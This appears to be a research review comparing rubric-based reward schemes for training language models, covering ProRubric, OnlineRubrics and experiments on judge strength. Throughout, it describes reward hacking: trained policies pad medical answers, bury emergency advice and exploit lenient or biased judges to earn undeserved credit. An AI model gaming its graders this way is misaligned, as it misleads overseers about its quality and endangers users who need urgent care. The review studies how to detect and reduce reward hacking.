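The evidence that answers got worse is strong in medicine, but answers to writing tasks clearly improved. Whether science answers got worse depends on how much padding a reader will accept for a more complete answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, although almost none of the answers it preferred passed the criterion about unhelpful or repeated material. GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the shorter, more focused answers. Training on the weighted sum also raised the 4B model's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, so it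 did not make the policies worse in general.

### What the weighted sum pays for

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for this conversation. One requires an emergency referral that isn't buried in long text. The other requires the response to ask for missing details or explain what to do in the likely situations. In another case, the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters. The trained policy's medical answers averaged 11,700 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

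To see why training encourages this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale. The middle column shows a control that groups the original criteria without rewording them.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
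| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming one more item raises the score about eight times as much as deleting the key recommendation lowers it. Adding correct material that nobody asked for raises it even more, by 22.7 points. The needless test has almost no effect on the score because no criterion forbids it.

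Another user, who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, asks what the cause could be. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, stating that the pain followed the accident earns 8, and mentioning whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury earns 7. Suppose two answers are otherwise identical, but one lists the warning signs while the other repeats the user's account of the accident and mentions whiplash. The second answer scores 5 points higher. If it also recommends a risky procedure the user doesn't need, it still scores higher unless one of the 32 criteria rules the procedure out.

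A policy can learn to repeat the user's words much more easily than it can learn to recognize when a patient needs urgent care. When both earn similar rewards, training will tend to reinforce the repetition first.

### From 32 criteria to four dimensions

Once, before training, ProRubric has DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions. It rewrites each group as a paragraph that describes what a good answer achieves and ends with a failure clause, which lists faults that make an answer fail the whole dimension. Each criterion belongs to exactly one dimension, and a dimension's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

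The question about the car accident has four dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Share of reward | Some of the faults that fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | 25% | No advice to get urgent care, or none about not eating or drinking |
| Possible causes | 118 | 51% | Only harmless causes, or a definite diagnosis |
| Tests to expect | 36 | 15% | No mention of CT scans of both regions |
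| Clear communication | 20 | 9% | Unexplained jargon |

In the formal description, a dimension counts only if the response meets all its criteria. With qᵢ equal to 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = (Σₖ Wₖ Πᵢ qᵢ) / (Σₖ Wₖ)

where Wₖ is the weight of dimension k and the product covers the criteria in that dimension. In practice, the judge reads the rewritten paragraph and gives one yes/no verdict, so nothing actually multiplies the individual results.

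Under this rule, the policy gains little from meeting an isolated criterion and more from completing a group whose other criteria it already usually meets. Suppose a rubric has 20 equal criteria and the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. Under the weighted sum, its expected reward rises by 0.5 points out of 100. If that criterion is in a group of four and the policy meets each of the other three half the time, independently, the expected reward rises by only 0.25 points. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, the expected reward rises by about 1.5 points.

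In the accident example, an answer that omits urgent care loses 59 points under ProRubric, whereas a single criterion in RubricHub has a weight of at most 10. But ProRubric still adds the dimension scores together, so this answer can earn 75% of the reward from the other three dimensions. Listing possible causes is worth twice as much as recognising the emergency, probably because more of the original criteria were about causes.

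A bad criterion also does more damage when criteria are grouped. An answer that tells the user to go straight to hospital but doesn't mention food or drink loses the same 59 points as one that tells the user to stay at home. Few people would consider these mistakes equally serious, even though the advice about eating and drinking is sensible for someone who may need surgery.

### Grouping or rewording?

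ProRubric groups the criteria, rewrites them and adds failure clauses. A control called raw-AND uses the same groups and weights but keeps the original wording, with an instruction to the judge that every criterion in a group must hold. The table gives results for the 4B medical policies, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
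| Original criteria, grouped (raw-AND) | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of ProRubric's 10.8-point gain in appropriateness. The remaining 1.9 points are less than the variation between runs. With the 8B model, grouping recovered 11.4 of 16.3 points. When GPT-5.6-luna rescored the 4B policies, the one with grouped criteria scored 22.4, compared with 20.3 for ProRubric and 14.4 for the weighted sum. So most of the medical gain on the physicians' criteria comes from grouping.

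The results for the general criteria are more mixed. The table shows the improvement over the weighted sum in the only training run with results for all four domains.

| Domain | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +11.0 | +20.4 |
| Dialogue | +7.6 | +6.6 |
| Science | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Writing | +1.5 | +5.8 |

On this measure, rewording seems to contribute about half of the medical gain and most of the gain in science and writing. But rewording alone doesn't explain the science result, because rewriting each criterion separately and keeping the weighted sum raised the score by only about 2 points. Science criteria often require a complete derivation, and the researchers think a judge struggles to check several at once unless they are first combined into a coherent description.

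Partial credit for each dimension worked as well as strict yes/no verdicts, and so did a single overall score for the unmodified list. The latter result resembles Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single score trained better policies than a weighted sum. None of these alternatives rewards each criterion separately.

Other changes helped much less or prevented learning. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria resulted in an appropriateness of 25.3. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but the rubric score was only 28.4, close to where it began.

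ProRubric reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Medical answers from the model trained with it still average 9,800 characters, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 80% of decided pairs. Simple imitation worked better in medicine. A 4B model fine-tuned on RubricHub's selected responses scored 66.3 for appropriateness, 12 points above the untrained model, with a rubric score of 35.1. However, GPT-5.1 wrote those responses, so the model was learning from a much stronger one. The fine-tuned model also lost 5 points on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, while the policies trained with either rubric reward gained about 3.

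### Were the rubrics written from prompts alone?

The medical, writing and dialogue rubrics all come from *RubricHub*, a set of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Its creators, most of them at the carmaker Li Auto, rejected direct generation because it can produce generic or invented criteria. Their method has three stages:

- Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each write a rubric with the prompt, a sample response and a list of principles in view.
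- A model merges these rubrics and removes duplicates and conflicts.
- A model reads two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes an excellent response exceptional.

The fourth set, RaR-Science, comes from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which gave the rubric generator a reference answer. So none of ProRubric's four training sets used direct generation, and its results don't show how badly a policy would behave after training on prompt-only rubrics.

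Comparing the domains doesn't show whether rubric length affects the loss either. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, which is closer to the number a generator typically writes from a prompt, and the loss was smaller in science than in medicine. But the tasks also differ, and the loss was smaller still in dialogue, which has long rubrics.

RubricHub compares its method with direct generation by GPT-5.1, training Qwen3-14B-Base on the medical prompts and adding the stages one at a time.

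| How the rubrics were written | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| From the prompt alone | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a sample response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With criteria for exceptional responses | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Prompt-only rubrics produced 88% of the total gain on HealthBench. This is encouraging for direct generation, but the starting model had never been trained to act as an assistant, so much of the gain may be an ordinary effect of post-training that a cruder reward could also produce. The first addition combines principles with a sample response, so it's unclear which helped.

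The HealthBench gain is also in the kind of score that ProRubric found could rise while appropriateness fell. Criteria based on what exceptional responses contain may encourage a policy to add more material. Testing on the consensus criteria would show whether the last stage improved the medical advice or only made it more extensive.

### Adding criteria during training

Another response to reward hacking is to update the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced OnlineRubrics, a method that looks for criteria a fixed rubric lacks. The paper later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

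In one of its examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any response that mentions limewater turning milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant fact about how calcium carbonate dissolves. Both get full marks, so the reward doesn't favor the useful addition.

At each training step, OnlineRubrics takes responses from the current policy and from a control, which is either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs and writes weighted criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover. It is instructed to watch for responses that exploit loopholes. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the rubric. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the responses on the full list, and the reward is still a weighted sum.

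Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of prompts with human-written rubrics. One set has 1,500 everyday requests with about 10 criteria each, and the other has 1,864 science and mathematics problems with 18 each. The table shows AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates for policies trained on the everyday requests, and GPQA-Diamond accuracy for policies trained on the science and mathematics problems.

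| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Judge's overall mark | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubrics | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics and RLCF's universal requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
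| Human rubrics and criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial policy as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about 8 points over fixed human rubrics, but correcting for length cuts the lead to 2.4 or 3.5 points. The same correction erases the 16-point gain that fixed human rubrics had over the untrained policy. As in the ProRubric experiments, the policy seems to have earned much of its reward by writing longer answers. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the differences of a point or two there could be due to chance.

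The model-written rubrics test direct generation, because o3-mini wrote them from the prompts alone. The policy trained on human rubrics did better than the one trained on model-written rubrics on seven of the paper's nine measures. Four of those seven use the paper's own test prompts, and two of those four are graded with the same kind of human rubrics, which favours the policy trained on them. On the public benchmarks, the human-rubric policy did much better only on AlpacaEval without the length correction.

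Comparing two responses worked better than examining one. But the rubric still omits any requirement that neither response meets, because the instructions forbid o3-mini to add criteria from its own knowledge.

Some new criteria penalise excessive detail, but others encourage even longer answers. For a prompt about preparing a chemical from glyoxal, the human rubric has 20 criteria, and OnlineRubrics added 13. Most of the additions require more content, such as purification steps and plans for larger-scale production, while one requires a concise answer. With a weighted sum, a policy can fail the concision criterion and still earn a higher total reward by meeting the others.

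Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding missing criteria. If g_U is the training update under the user's true preferences and g_R is the update under the rubric, then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · ‖w_I‖₁

where ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria, and the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. As the missing weight shrinks, the maximum error shrinks too. The argument assumes that the judge is correct, that the new criteria are ones the user cares about, and that true quality is a weighted sum. ProRubric's researchers dispute the last assumption, because no number of extra details makes up for failing to send an emergency patient to hospital.

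Updating the rubric can also introduce new errors. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops between the rubric and the policy, gradual drift in the criteria, and dependence on the model that evaluates responses. A fixed rubric avoids these problems but gives the policy more time to learn its gaps. *Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric fixed but varies which criteria count. A standard template then earns reward less reliably, but the method can't add a requirement the rubric lacks.

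### Missing criteria, summing or the judge's errors?

ProRubric includes an experiment that helps separate the effect of missing criteria from the effect of summing. The experiment added to every medical rubric one criterion requiring the response to answer what was asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. The table gives the 4B policies' appropriateness.

| Reward | Without the extra criterion | With it |
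|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion and changing how the criteria are combined each helped by 6 to 11 points. Doing both recovered 17 of the 28 points lost in training on the weighted sum. Both causes therefore seem to matter, and both repairs seem to be needed.

This probably overstates what one new criterion can do, because it requires almost the same thing as the physicians' test. The judge also applied the criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the opposite verdict in 52% of a sample of cases where the judge had failed the untrained model's answer. The researchers conclude that the criterion worked mainly by discouraging long answers.

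All the rubric-reward policies in the ProRubric experiments were trained with the same judge, so the experiments can't show how much harm it did. Its errors do seem to have mattered. Doubao-lite passed the untrained model on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, and this rose to about 45% after training on the weighted sum. The policy had apparently learned to write answers that this family of judges accepts too easily.

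In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) isolated this cause by changing the judge and keeping the rubrics the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with RubricHub rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share, by weight, that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

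| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 with the weaker judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it was still rising at the end with the stronger judge. Both judges made similar kinds of error. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. ProRubric risks the same error because each of its dimensions combines many requirements, and a lenient judge could accept an answer that meets most of them.

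Since three frontier judges are expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign. They give the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less probable it makes those responses when the rubric is removed from its input. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In every run, the measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. The method can't detect a gap in the rubric, because it measures progress towards that rubric.

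The stronger judge didn't fully solve the problem, since judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, cites this figure from the work. The trained responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to faults the rubrics don't mention. But a judge without a rubric uses neither the criteria nor the weighted sum, so this comparison can't separate their effects. ProRubric's raw-AND control can, and it shows that summing accounts for about a third of the lost appropriateness in medicine.

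OnlineRubrics varies the criteria while keeping the judge and the weighted sum the same. Its gains are evidence that the human-written rubrics had gaps, but Rezaei and colleagues did not measure how often the judge gave undeserved credit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives the judge known biases so that researchers can watch the policy learn to exploit them. This makes the cause clear, but only for errors that come from biases of this kind.

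None of these experiments trains policies on prompt-only rubrics and varies all three factors. Researchers could add the missing requirements to half of a set of prompt-only rubrics, then train policies on each half with a weighted sum and with grouped criteria, under both a weak and a strong judge. Scoring the eight policies on the consensus criteria would show how much each factor contributes.
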